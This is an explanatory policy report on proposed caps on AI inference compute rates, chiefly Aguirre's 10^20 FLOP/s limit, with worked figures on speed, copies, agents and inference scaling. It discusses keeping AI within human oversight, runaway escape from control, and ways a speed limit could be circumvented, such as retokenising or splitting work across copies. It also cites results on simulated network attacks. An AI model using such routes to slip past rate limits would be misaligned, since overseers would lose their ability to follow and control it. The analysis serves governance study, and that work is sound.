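# Caps on the inference computation rate of AI systems

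## What an inference rate cap is and who has proposed one

An inference rate cap is a legal limit on the number of arithmetic operations per second that an AI system may use while it runs. Most rules and proposals on AI computing power concern the computation used to build a system. A rate cap applies later, when the finished system answers questions, writes software or carries out tasks. The most precisely specified version comes from the physicist Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology. In March 2025 he proposed a ceiling of 10^20 operations per second, alongside a separate ceiling of 10^27 operations in total. No AI law in force contains a rate cap.

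### Training, inference and the units of computation

Developers train a modern AI model by running large amounts of text and other data through it and adjusting its internal numerical values, the parameters, until its predictions improve. The usual measure of this work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. *Close the Gates* (Aguirre, 2024) cites an estimate of about 2×10^25 FLOP for training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

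Inference is running a trained model to produce outputs. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word, and it performs roughly two operations per token for every parameter in use. A model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time therefore needs about 2×10^11 FLOP to write one token. The computation used to train GPT-4 would be enough for such a model to write a hundred trillion tokens.

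FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures speed. If Anyone Builds It's *Article II*, part of a draft treaty on superintelligence, gives sixteen of NVIDIA's H100 chips a combined capacity of 15,840 trillion FLOP/s, or about 10^15 FLOP/s each. Many writers use "FLOPS" for the speed and "FLOPs" for the count, but some use either for both, so "10^20 FLOPs" can mean either a rate or a total. The speed can describe either a machine or a workload. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats it as a property of hardware that indicates how large a training run a cluster of chips could handle. A rate cap in Aguirre's sense concerns the operations per second that go into a particular system's outputs.

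A copy is one continuously running session of a model, and many copies can share the same chips. A copy of the 100-billion-parameter model that writes 50 tokens per second uses 10^13 FLOP/s, about a hundredth of an H100's theoretical maximum. An agent is a model that runs in a loop, planning, using tools and acting over many steps. An agent that takes 200 steps and writes 5,000 tokens at each writes a million tokens in total and uses about 2×10^17 FLOP on the writing alone.

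### Aguirre's two limits

*Keep the Future Human*, a 2025 essay by Aguirre, includes a policy chapter titled *How to not build AGI*. In it, Aguirre asks every jurisdiction that hosts AI systems to impose two hard limits, a cap of 10^27 FLOP on the total compute that goes into any AI output and a rate cap of 10^20 FLOP/s. He presents both figures as starting points, "adjustable as appropriate".

Reporting would be required well below the caps, starting at a total of 10^25 FLOP or a rate of 10^18 FLOP/s. Companies would at first send a regulator good-faith estimates every quarter, and later attach a cryptographically attested figure for both total and rate to each output. Aguirre equates 10^18 FLOP/s very roughly to a thousand H100 chips doing inference, or to a hundred B200s, NVIDIA's newest chips at the time, worth about $5 million. The rate cap is a hundred times higher, which by the same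 conversion is about 100,000 H100s, or 10,000 B200s worth roughly $500 million at early 2025 prices.

The *Appendixes* to Keep the Future Human define the inference compute rate, the quantity the cap limits, as the computation used to produce an output divided by the time since the previous output. Aguirre counts every computation that could have changed the output, a set he calls the compute causal graph. For a single model running steadily, he adds, the rate is approximately the speed of the whole cluster that runs it. In that case, the cap limits how large a cluster one system may occupy.

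The appendixes also sort AI systems into five risk tiers. The fourth tier is for systems that combine strong autonomy, generality and intelligence. These are still legal if the developer gets a safety plan approved before training and has a safety case that guarantees bounded risk before deployment. Only the fifth tier prohibits both training and deployment, until an international agreement lifts the cap. It covers "any model that also exceeds" 10^27 FLOP in training or 10^20 FLOP/s in inference. The word "also" suggests that the model must already belong in the fourth tier, whereas the chapter's provision applies to AI outputs in general. A large but narrow system, such as a weather model, would therefore fall under the chapter's provision but perhaps not under the fifth tier.

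The 10^27 figure has a similar ambiguity, with larger consequences. In the chapter, it covers all the computation behind an output, including the computation spent running the model, while in the tier table it covers training alone. Under the chapter's wording, a system running at the full permitted rate of 10^20 per second, with each output feeding into the next and no human input to break the chain, would use up its total allowance in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. Under the table's wording, it could run at that rate indefinitely.

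Aguirre also proposes an order of events. The United States would first ask companies to stop any new training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. Within about a year, it would require registration of training runs above 10^25 FLOP and closer verification of any fast-linked cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s. The United States, China and the other countries that make advanced chips would then negotiate an agreement and create an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Limits agreed between the agency and its members would become legally binding in those countries, and the agency could later lower them to offset better algorithms. A binding limit on inference would come only at the end of this sequence, because the initial pause covers only training.

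### What the caps are for

Aguirre's stated aim is only to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, in which AI systems improve themselves, or build their successors, until they far exceed human ability and escape human control. *How to not build AGI* says that a cap on total computation, together with a rate limit on inference, can "likely" prevent this but might still allow "some powerful and dangerous systems".

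Aguirre sees speed as one of the ways in which people lose control of AI. He compares a human overseer to a chief executive who, with the right staff, can understand the broad picture of a large company and make decisions about it. If everyone else in the company worked at a hundred times the executive's speed, the executive could no longer keep up, even if nobody meant to disobey. A superintelligent system would differ from its overseer in complexity as well as speed.

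Aguirre expects the caps to be much less effective against artificial general intelligence (AGI) short of that point. Keep the Future Human calls a limit on computation or inference a somewhat blunt tool, because computation is a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. It says such a limit is unlikely to prevent AGI powerful enough to disrupt society or civilization, "unless it is quite low". For those systems, Aguirre relies on licensing and strict legal liability, including personal liability for executives in some cases. Developers whose models stay under a threshold at least ten times below the caps, so no higher than 10^26 FLOP and 10^19 FLOP/s, would qualify for a safe harbor and keep ordinary fault-based liability.

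Given this admission, a wave of job losses or AI-assisted cyberattacks under a 10^20 FLOP/s cap would not mean the proposal had failed by Aguirre's own standard. The admission also makes the choice of number important, and a cap that allows about 100,000 H100s is hard to describe as quite low.

### How the numbers changed

The essay went through four versions between 2023 and 2025. An early version left both limits as letters, N and M, and gave concrete values only in a footnote about consumer graphics cards. The September 2024 version replaced the letters with numbers, although an "N" remained in its first step. The last version changed both numbers.

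| Version | Limit on total computation | Limit on rate | Rate limit in H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | N (10^25 FLOP in a footnote) | M (10^16 FLOP/s in a footnote) | about 10 |
| September 2024 | 10^26 FLOP | 10^16 FLOP/s | about 10 |
| March 2025 | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | about 100,000 |

The limit on total computation rose tenfold with each revision, while the limit on rate stayed the same at first and then rose ten-thousandfold in a single revision. The 2025 reporting threshold, 10^18 FLOP/s, is a hundred times the 2024 threshold for prohibiting a system from running.

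Aguirre explains the larger total, 10^27 FLOP, in a footnote to the 2025 essay. It exceeds the training computation of any system then in existence, and he adds that a larger or smaller number might be justified as people learn more about how capability grows with computation. The essay gives no reason for choosing the rate of 10^20 FLOP/s.

Aguirre justified the older figure in 2024 by the need for human oversight. He argued that people cannot stay meaningfully involved in a system that operates dramatically faster than they do, so the most powerful and general components should not far outpace them. He took a leaked figure for GPT-4 of 560 trillion FLOP per token and assumed that about 7 tokens per second matches the speed of human thought. Multiplying these gives a little under 4×10^15 FLOP/s, so a cap of 10^16 FLOP/s would have limited a GPT-4-class model to between two and three times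 human speed.

The leaked figure is almost certainly a thousand times too high. At two operations per parameter, 560 trillion FLOP per token would require a model that uses 280 trillion parameters at once, about 700 times as many as Llama 3.1 405B, the large Meta model that Aguirre also mentions. The figure was probably meant to be 560 billion. With that correction, 10^16 FLOP/s allows about 18,000 tokens per second, roughly 2,500 times the assumed pace of human thought. Aguirre writes that NVIDIA's figures for running the Llama model give comparable results, but this can be true only of the capacity of the chips set aside to serve a conversation, because the model performs far fewer operations.

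Aguirre also supports 10^16 with two comparisons that do not depend on the leak. He notes that 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s matches very rough estimates of the human brain's computing capacity, and that 10^16 FLOP/s sustained for thirty years comes to about 10^25 FLOP, close to the training computation of GPT-4. These comparisons are a reason to regard the number as human in scale, but they do not show that a language model under the cap would write or reason at human speed. So even the strict 2024 limit, taken as a count of operations, would not have achieved what Aguirre wanted.

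The origin of the 10^20 FLOP/s figure is uncertain. One possible precedent is the 2023 US executive order on AI. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes how the order used the same figure as a reporting threshold for computing clusters. The figure may instead have been chosen to fit the proposal's cap on training computation. Aguirre remarks that the two reporting thresholds fit together because a cluster running at 10^18 FLOP/s would reach 10^25 FLOP in several months, and the two caps have the same ratio. If that was the reasoning, the rate cap lets a system run on about as much hardware as it would take to train the largest permitted model in four months. That rule would be coherent, but it has little to do with keeping AI near human speed.

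The cap also applies to something different. The 2024 text would cap the rate of inference "on a given neural network", and suggested a minimum time interval between successive computations as one precise way to do this. The 2025 text would cap a whole AI system, made up of connected neural networks and other software. Because the networks in a system would share one limit, that limit needs to be higher, which may explain some of the increase. Aguirre does not make this argument, and it seems unlikely to explain all of a ten-thousandfold increase.

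### Other proposals and the law

Few other plans set a numerical limit on speed. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international agreements on AI and found strict limits in FLOP/s in two of them. Aguirre proposes a limit of 10^20, and Andrea Miotti and colleagues propose a limit of 10^19, with regulation starting at 10^17. The 10^19 limit is not necessarily an inference cap, because a limit in FLOP/s can also restrict how much hardware anyone may operate, whatever the hardware is doing. Two other proposals in the comparison include restrictions on a chip's rate of operations among their hardware controls, as a means of enforcement.

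The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted an agreement that would limit training but set no maximum speed for running models. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the agreement would prohibit any training above 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's limit on total computation. It would also cover clusters with at least the capacity of sixteen H100s, about 1.6×10^16 FLOP/s. That threshold is close to Aguirre's 2024 rate limit, but MIRI uses it only to define which clusters fall under the treaty's rules.

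Some caps that cover a time period also differ from an inference rate cap. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) distinguishes restrictions on hardware capacity from "FLOP caps", which limit how many operations a researcher or company may use over a period. A company under a yearly FLOP cap could use most of its allowance in one week on one very fast system. A cap on each system's operations per second would forbid that burst but would not limit how many systems the company ran.

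Existing law applies to training. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains that models have grown more capable as developers trained them with more computation, so training computation gives regulators a rough early sign of dangerous ability. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reviewed the three main regimes as they stood in September 2026, none of which addresses inference. The European Union's AI Act, which is in force, presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP pose a systemic risk and places extra obligations on them. The US executive order of 2023 required reports above 10^26 FLOP, but the government has since revoked it. Britain's emerging code of practice for frontier AI uses comparable thresholds and has no statutory force.

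Ansari regards that silence as a gap. A capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that reasons longer or samples many answers. The second model would fall below both the European and the former American thresholds. This is a reason to regulate inference, but it does not by itself favor a cap on the rate, since longer reasoning can also run slowly.

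In late 2026, company leaders asked for rules on how far advanced AI may go, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarizes an Axios report. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, a pause before a new model is used to help build the next one, and a government power to block training or releases. None of these proposals had become law by early December. Parekh, who writes a newsletter on AI, expected them to shape the rules of 2027, under the Congress that sits from January.

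Several ideas in this debate resemble a rate cap in name or purpose but limit something else. Amodei's waiting period, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calls a "speed limit", delays the use of a new model to develop its successor. The delay is 60 to 90 days in the proposed law and 14 days under Anthropic's own policy. The 15% research-compute cap in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) limits the share of a company's computing power used to make models more capable, regardless of how fast any one system runs. A limit on capability restricts what a model can do or when developers may build it. For example, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines "pacing the frontier" in terms of when AI above a specified level of ability appears.

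## How a fixed compute rate divides among speed, copies and length of reasoning

A rate cap gives an AI system a budget of operations per second. Three quantities multiply together to use up that budget:

operations per second = copies × tokens per second per copy × operations per token

The last quantity depends mostly on the size of the model. *Cost-Optimal Grouped-Query Attention for Long-Context Modeling* (2025) puts it at roughly 2N + 4TLd. The first term is two operations for each of the model's N parameters. The second is the computation for attention, the step in which the model compares a new token with all the earlier ones. It grows with T, the number of tokens already in the context (the text the model is working from), with L, the number of layers, and with d, the width of the attention step. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for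 any one token. For these models, *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) counts only the active parameters.

In a short conversation the attention term is small, and the first calculations here leave it out.

### The budget under a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s

A model with 10^11 active parameters uses 2×10^11 FLOP per token, so a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s allows it to process 5×10^8 tokens per second. Google's announced total for 2026 is 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month across all its products, which the blogger mithils3 converts to about 1.2×10^9 tokens per second in *There Will Never Be Enough Compute*. One system at the cap could process about two fifths as many tokens as all of Google's products combined, although Google's total includes models of many sizes.

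The operator can divide the 5×10^8 tokens per second in any way. That rate is enough for 10 million copies at 50 tokens per second, a typical speed for a leading model in 2026, or for 500,000 copies at 1,000 tokens per second.

These figures assume that the cap applies to the achieved rate, meaning the operations the chips actually perform. The same cap on the peak rate, which is what the chips could perform in theory, allows fewer copies because chips leave most of their arithmetic capacity idle when generating text. Erdil estimates a utilization of about 17% for Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model at a practical speed on H100 chips. At 10% utilization, hardware with a peak of 10^20 FLOP/s achieves 10^19, and the budget falls to 5×10^7 tokens per second.

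| Speed of each copy (tokens per second) | One copy's share of a cap on achieved rate | Copies under a cap on achieved rate | Copies under a cap on peak rate, at 10% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 millionths | 50 million | 5 million |
| 50 | 0.1 millionths | 10 million | 1 million |
| 200 | 0.4 millionths | 2.5 million | 250,000 |
| 1,000 | 2 millionths | 500,000 | 50,000 |

One copy that writes 1,000 tokens per second uses 2×10^14 FLOP/s, two millionths of the cap. A single copy would have to write 500 million tokens per second to reach the cap. The cap limits the product of speed and number of copies, so an operator can run one very fast copy and still have almost all of the permitted compute left.

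### What limits the speed of one copy

A language model generates each token from all the tokens before it, so it cannot start on the hundredth token until it has finished the ninety-ninth. For each token, the chip must also fetch every active parameter from its memory. In Erdil's simplest formula, the time per token is either the time to fetch the parameters or the time to do the arithmetic, whichever is longer.

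According to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, NVIDIA's B200 chip moves 8 terabytes per second from memory and has a peak of 9,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers. At 4 bits per parameter, a 100-billion-parameter model takes up 50 gigabytes. To generate one token, the B200 needs 6.25 milliseconds to fetch the parameters but only about 0.02 milliseconds to do the arithmetic. It can therefore generate at most 160 tokens per second for a single user, and its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

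Providers fill the idle time by batching, or serving many conversations at once. The chip fetches each parameter once and applies it to every conversation in the batch. Erdil calculates that fetching and arithmetic take equally long at a batch size of pC/2B, where p is the number of bytes per parameter, C the chip's operations per second and B its memory bandwidth. For the B200 example, this is about 280 conversations. In theory, each of the 280 users gets the same 160 tokens per second as a single user would, while the chip's achieved rate rises from 3.2×10^13 to 9×10^15 FLOP/s. A count of operations per second is therefore much more useful for estimating the size of the batch than the speed of any copy in it.

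In practice, batching slows each user down, because every conversation adds its own memory and network traffic, but it also lowers the cost per token. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites a test on NVIDIA's A800 chips in which the cost fell by a factor of 2.6 as the number of simultaneous requests rose from 8 to 48, and reports an even steeper fall at lighter loads. This trade-off matters enough to the industry that MLCommons, the consortium behind a widely used set of AI hardware benchmarks, now plots total tokens per second against tokens per second per user for each system it tests.

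#### Adding more chips

An operator can also split a model across several chips, so that each fetches only part of the parameters. The chips must then combine their partial results, which they do four times per layer in Erdil's analysis. Each exchange takes only microseconds, but the delay grows with the number of chips, so beyond a certain point adding another chip makes the model slower.

By Erdil's simplified formula, adding chips stops speeding up a single copy of a model after a few dozen at most. Llama 3 8B reaches its maximum of 966 tokens per second on 11 H100s, Llama 3 70B reaches 234 on 26, and the much larger GPT-3 reaches 148 on 42. The 100-billion-parameter model, with 80 layers and 16-bit parameters, reaches about 205 on 33. Even if a regulator counted the full theoretical capacity of those 33 chips, this copy would use 3.3×10^16 FLOP/s, or one three-thousandth of the cap. The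 rest of the allowance could be used to run more copies, but not to speed this one up.

Larger models are slower. Erdil's rule of thumb is that speed falls with the square root of the number of parameters, so a model four times as large runs half as fast. In Google's measurements, its PaLM models fit the rule closely, taking 4 milliseconds per token at 8 billion parameters, 13 at 62 billion and 32 at 540 billion.

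#### How much speed costs in copies

A cap on the peak rate restricts speed slightly more than a cap on the achieved rate, because fast service leaves more of the hardware idle. In Erdil's fuller model, a good compromise between price and speed for Llama 3.1 405B is 61 tokens per second, with 58 conversations sharing 8 H100s. The maximum is 122 tokens per second, with one conversation on 48 H100s. A fleet of 100,000 H100s, roughly the cap, could run about 725,000 copies at 61 tokens per second or about 2,100 at 122. The figure of 2,100 is an extreme, since the operator could add some conversations with little loss of speed.

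Market prices suggest a milder trade-off between speed and number of copies. When Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, it charged up to six times the standard price per token for 2.5 times the speed, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reported. If the price was proportional to chip time, each chip produced a sixth as many tokens in fast mode and supported a fifteenth as many copies. This is a rough estimate, because Anthropic's profit margins may differ between the modes. But an operator under a cap on peak rate could still run tens of thousands of fast copies.

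#### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding partly avoids the need to generate one token at a time. A small, fast model predicts the next several tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, because checking a known sequence, unlike generating a new one, can be done in parallel. The large model accepts each predicted token with a probability that depends on how likely each model rated it. At the first rejection, it discards the remaining predictions and draws a replacement for the rejected token. The final text has exactly the same probability distribution as if the large model had generated it alone.

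If the small model makes γ guesses at a time and the large model accepts each with probability α, Erdil's formula gives an average of (1−α^γ)/(1−α) tokens per pass. Four guesses, each with an 80% chance of acceptance, yield about three tokens. The large model does the arithmetic for four tokens to gain three, so it does about a third more arithmetic per token. Erdil estimates that speculative decoding doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B, from 35 to 71 tokens per second, and raises the cost per token by only 12%. Using more operations to save time makes sense when the arithmetic units would otherwise sit idle, because the extra operations then add little to the cost.

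### Fast modes and specialized chips in 2026

During 2026 the leading companies began to sell speed as a separate product. Claude Opus 5 writes 52.8 tokens per second in its standard mode, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Its fast mode, at 2.5 times that speed, would reach about 130. Anthropic's *Fast mode* guide for its coding tool says that fast mode runs the same model in a different configuration, with no change in quality. The price of a million output tokens fell from $150 in the first fast mode, for Opus 4.6, to $40 in the November version for Opus 5.5.

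OpenAI has increased speed further with chips from Cerebras, which designs hardware for fast inference. In February, OpenAI released a smaller coding model that writes more than 1,000 tokens per second (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark*, 2026). In August, it introduced Ultrafast mode, which runs the full-sized GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second, as much as 14 times its standard speed (OpenAI, *Previewing Ultrafast mode*, 2026). Cerebras's own account, *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026), puts that at 11 times as fast as Claude Fable 5 and 5 times as fast as Opus 4.8 in fast mode.

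Specialized chips gain speed mainly by keeping parameters in very fast memory close to the arithmetic units. The early chips from Groq, another maker of inference hardware, had a memory bandwidth of up to 80 terabytes per second, compared with 3.3 for an H100. Erdil notes that they were only two to three times as fast in practice because communication delays remained. He estimates that doubling memory bandwidth alone cuts the time per token by 20% or less in short contexts. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Nvidia's dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production* that NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPX, a dedicated inference accelerator that uses this approach, went into full production in August.

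General-purpose chips can also run models at high speed. OpenAI runs the Ultrafast mode of GPT-6 Astra on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. Harris (2026) reports in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* that this mode runs at up to eight times the standard speed. A regulator therefore could not identify fast systems just by looking for unusual chips.

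None of these products comes close to the cap. If GPT-5.6 Sol used a trillion parameters for every token, one copy running at 750 tokens per second would perform 1.5×10^15 FLOP/s, or 15 millionths of the cap. That speed is still more than a hundred times Aguirre's 2024 figure of 7 tokens per second for human thought, so OpenAI already sells a product with the speed gap described in his chief-executive comparison.

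### Length of reasoning

Many models write a long chain of reasoning before answering, which improves results on hard problems. Each reasoning token takes as much computation as any other token, so longer reasoning means fewer answers per second. With 5×10^8 tokens per second, the 100-billion-parameter model could give a million answers of 500 tokens every second, or 50,000 answers of 10,000 tokens. Claude Opus 5 can write up to 128,000 tokens in one response. At that length, the same token rate would allow about 3,900 answers per second, ignoring the computation needed for attention.

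The cap does not limit how long a model reasons about any one question. A copy running at 52.8 tokens per second takes about 40 minutes to write 128,000 tokens, and a copy running at 750 takes less than three. Either way, this takes about 2.6×10^16 FLOP, equal to a quarter of a millisecond of computation at the full permitted rate. An operator close to the cap who wanted longer reasoning could run fewer copies or let users wait. Letting users wait would spread the operations over more time and leave the rate unchanged.

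### Long contexts and agents

The attention term matters once the context becomes long. *Cheaply Evaluating Inference Efficiency Metrics for Autoregressive Transformer APIs* (2023) derives the operations per token for a standard model as 24h²l(1 + i/6h), where h is the model's width, l the number of layers and i the number of tokens so far. Attention therefore takes as many operations as the parameters do when the context reaches six times the width. For a 100-billion-parameter model with 80 layers and a width of 10,000, this happens at about 60,000 tokens. At a million tokens, the longest context that Claude Opus 5 accepts, each new token takes about 17 times as many operations as in a short conversation. The cap would then allow about 590,000 copies at 50 tokens per second, compared with 10 million in short conversations.

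Reading also takes a lot of compute, but it is much faster than writing because the model can process all the words of an existing text in parallel. *Context Parallelism for Scalable Million-Token Inference* (2024) reports that Llama 3 405B read a million tokens, about 750,000 words, in 77 seconds on 128 H100s. That is 13,000 tokens per second for a single session, about a hundred times Erdil's maximum writing speed for a model of this size. The reading took 4.9×10^18 FLOP, five sixths of it for attention. A system at the cap could read about twenty such texts every second.

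This computation is substantial for agents, because they return to the same context at every step. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that long tasks with many steps now dominate the inference traffic of commercial providers. Its benchmark of coding agents has contexts of up to a million tokens and frequent bursts of sub-agents, which are additional copies that work on parts of the task. To avoid repeating work, providers use a KV cache, which stores the intermediate results for text that a model has already read. In the benchmark, the cache already holds the results for more than 95% of the text that the agents return to.

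The agent in the earlier example writes a million tokens over 200 steps. If all of them stay in its context and the model uses a cache, attention raises the total from 2×10^17 FLOP to about 1.8×10^18. Without a cache, the model would have to reread its whole context at every step, and the total would be about 1.3×10^20 FLOP. An operator at the cap could therefore run about seventy times as many of these agents with a cache as without one.

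Cached text still uses memory bandwidth, since the chip must fetch the stored results for every new token. For Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters, Erdil calculates that the chip must fetch 36 gigabytes of cache per token at a context of 100,000 tokens. With more than seven conversations in a batch, the chip spends longer fetching the cache than the parameters. This makes long-context work slow and expensive without adding operations. A fleet of agents could therefore keep many chips busy while achieving only a modest computation rate.

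Some model designs instead do more arithmetic to reduce memory traffic. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 compresses its cache with multi-head latent attention, which greatly reduces memory traffic but takes about four times as much arithmetic for attention. Under a cap on achieved operations, that design would use more of the allowance than a conventional one with the same output. The cap would therefore give developers a reason unrelated to safety to prefer models that move more data and calculate less.

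Changing speed mid-task also has a cost. Anthropic keeps separate caches for its fast and standard modes, so a user who switches during a long conversation pays for the model to reread some or all of it.

### What a limit on speed would have to cap

A rule meant to keep AI systems from outpacing the people who oversee them would have to limit the speed of each copy directly, for example in tokens per second. A ceiling of 70 tokens per second, ten times Aguirre's figure for human thought, would permit Claude Opus 5 in its standard mode and rule out every fast mode described above. It would apply equally to small and large models.

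Keep the Future Human comes close to this idea by listing, among the controls that chip makers could build into hardware, a "speed limit" on how fast a model runs. This is separate from a meter that licenses a certain quantity of computing time, operations or tokens. Its numbered policy provisions, however, do not include a speed limit. The paper suggests that the limit could work by allowing each chip to connect only to a list of other chips. Judging by Erdil's figures, that list would probably have to be very short, because Llama 3.1 405B already writes 61 tokens per second on 8 H100s, and a rule that allowed clusters of a few hundred chips would not slow any of the models he examined.

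Providers are better placed to enforce a limit of this kind, since they already measure the relevant quantities. Anthropic's *Fast mode* documentation describes separate limits on each customer's fast-mode tokens per minute, and each response is labeled with the speed used. These limits apply to a customer's total traffic, so a rule on individual copies would require measuring each copy separately. That could start with tokens per second per user, the measure in MLCommons' benchmarks.

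Tokens are an imperfect unit because a developer could change the model's vocabulary so that each token stands for more text, which would let the model write faster without breaking the rule. The rule would also have to state whether it covers reading, since a single session can already read thousands of tokens per second. And a copy limited to 70 tokens per second could hand parts of its task to other copies, each within the limit.

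For agents, a limit on actions per second might serve oversight better than a limit on token speed. An overseer mainly needs to follow what an agent does, such as the files it changes, the messages it sends and the purchases it makes. Token speed can be a poor measure of how fast an agent acts, because agents spend part of their time waiting for tools. If an agent spends half its time writing and half waiting for programs to run, a model that writes eight times as fast completes the whole task only about 1.8 times as fast. A limit on actions would account for the waiting, but regulators would have to define an action, and a single command can delete one file or an entire database.

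Neither kind of limit would restrict the number of copies. If each copy were held to 50 tokens per second, a company with enough hardware could still run 10 million copies, or 100 million. A government worried about both speed and numbers would need one cap on each copy's speed and another, like the 10^20 FLOP/s cap, on the total computation rate.

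## What AI systems gain from longer reasoning, repeated attempts and more agents

Aguirre's case for a rate cap assumes that a system that performs more operations per second can do more, including more that is dangerous. An operator can use extra inference on a task by having one copy of the system work longer, having many copies attempt the task independently, or dividing it among many agents. Working longer increases the total number of operations but not the rate. Using many copies or agents also raises the rate, unless the operator runs them one after another.

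### Longer reasoning

A model that writes a longer chain of reasoning can split a problem into steps, try an approach, detect a mistake and start again. An agent does the same with tools, for example by running a program, reading the error message and trying a fix. When the record of its work no longer fits in the context window, the surrounding software replaces the older part with a summary so the agent can continue.

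Some of the most detailed measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with budgets of 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt, counting both what a model read and what it wrote. On FrontierMath, a set of expert-level math problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased the share of problems solved by an average of 11.7 percentage points, although the test used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. On Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge in many fields, going from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 11.9 points. On HealthBench, which scores answers to medical questions against criteria written by doctors, a budget about 600 times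 the usual one added only 0.3 points.

Scores on two software engineering benchmarks rose little when agents were given more than the usual budget, but that budget is already several million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on these benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million tokens. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work. An agent can run its code or test an attack on a computer system, but a model answering a medical question has no comparable way to check its answer.

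Each further gain also takes more computation than the last. In March 2026, AISI reported that success on its cybersecurity tasks rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the token budget added about the same amount, and halving it would remove only that amount. In simulated attacks on a corporate network and an industrial control system, AISI found that using ten times as many tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no plateau. Better models made a larger difference. With a fixed budget of 10 million tokens, a model released in August 2024 completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps in the corporate attack, while one released in February 2026 completed 9.8.

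AISI defines a model's time horizon as the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models on AISI's narrow cybersecurity tasks, raising the token budget 20-fold, from 2.5 million to 50 million, lengthened the horizon about sevenfold, from about 2 hours to about 14.

AISI also looked for the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve each of 289 tasks, 211 of them from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI time horizons. Tasks that take people longer needed more tokens. AISI's rough guide is thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These figures are only orders of magnitude, because they rise faster than AISI's fitted curve, under which a task sixty times as long needs at most about sixty times as many tokens.

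None of these budgets is large compared with a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s. Leaving aside caching and attention, a model that uses a trillion parameters for every token would need about 10^20 FLOP to process 50 million tokens. The cap would allow that much computation every second, but an attempt spreads it over hours.

### Repeated attempts

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A 5% chance becomes 40% after ten attempts and more than 99% after a hundred. Real gains are usually smaller. Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so they all fail on some of the same problems. Someone must also pick out the correct answer, which is easy when a computer can check a proof and much harder when the output is a business plan.

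McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten attempts that each received a tenth of the tokens. They counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded, which assumes that a successful attempt can always be identified.

| Benchmark | Total tokens | Solved in one long attempt | Solved in at least one of ten short attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% |
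| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| TerminalBench (software) | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% |

The largest gain was on HealthBench, but it is the hardest to obtain in practice. The benchmark gives partial credit, so the researchers counted any score above the median as a success. Models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one, and a user without the scoring criteria would not know which to keep. On most benchmarks, scores fell when the researchers counted only the first or last answer in each attempt. A small pilot suggested that having another model choose among the answers could recover much of this loss on some benchmarks.

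In a separate comparison, letting a model submit repeated answers to Humanity's Last Exam raised its score by 25.2 percentage points when researchers told it whether each answer was correct, and by 9.3 points when they did not.

Splitting the budget also leaves fewer tokens for each attempt. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten attempts did better than one once the total budget reached about 219,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, this took at least 9 million. Newer models gained less from splitting than older ones, and on FrontierMath three of the newest did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. This weakens the case for a rate cap, because parallel attempts use up the permitted rate much faster than a single long attempt, and the best models seem to rely on them less.

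### Inference in place of training

Ansari's worry about training thresholds, that a model can stay below them and make up the difference with inference, depends on how much training the extra inference can replace. At the University of Oxford, Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offered a rule of thumb for the exchange between inference and pre-training, the main stage of training on large amounts of text:

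effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

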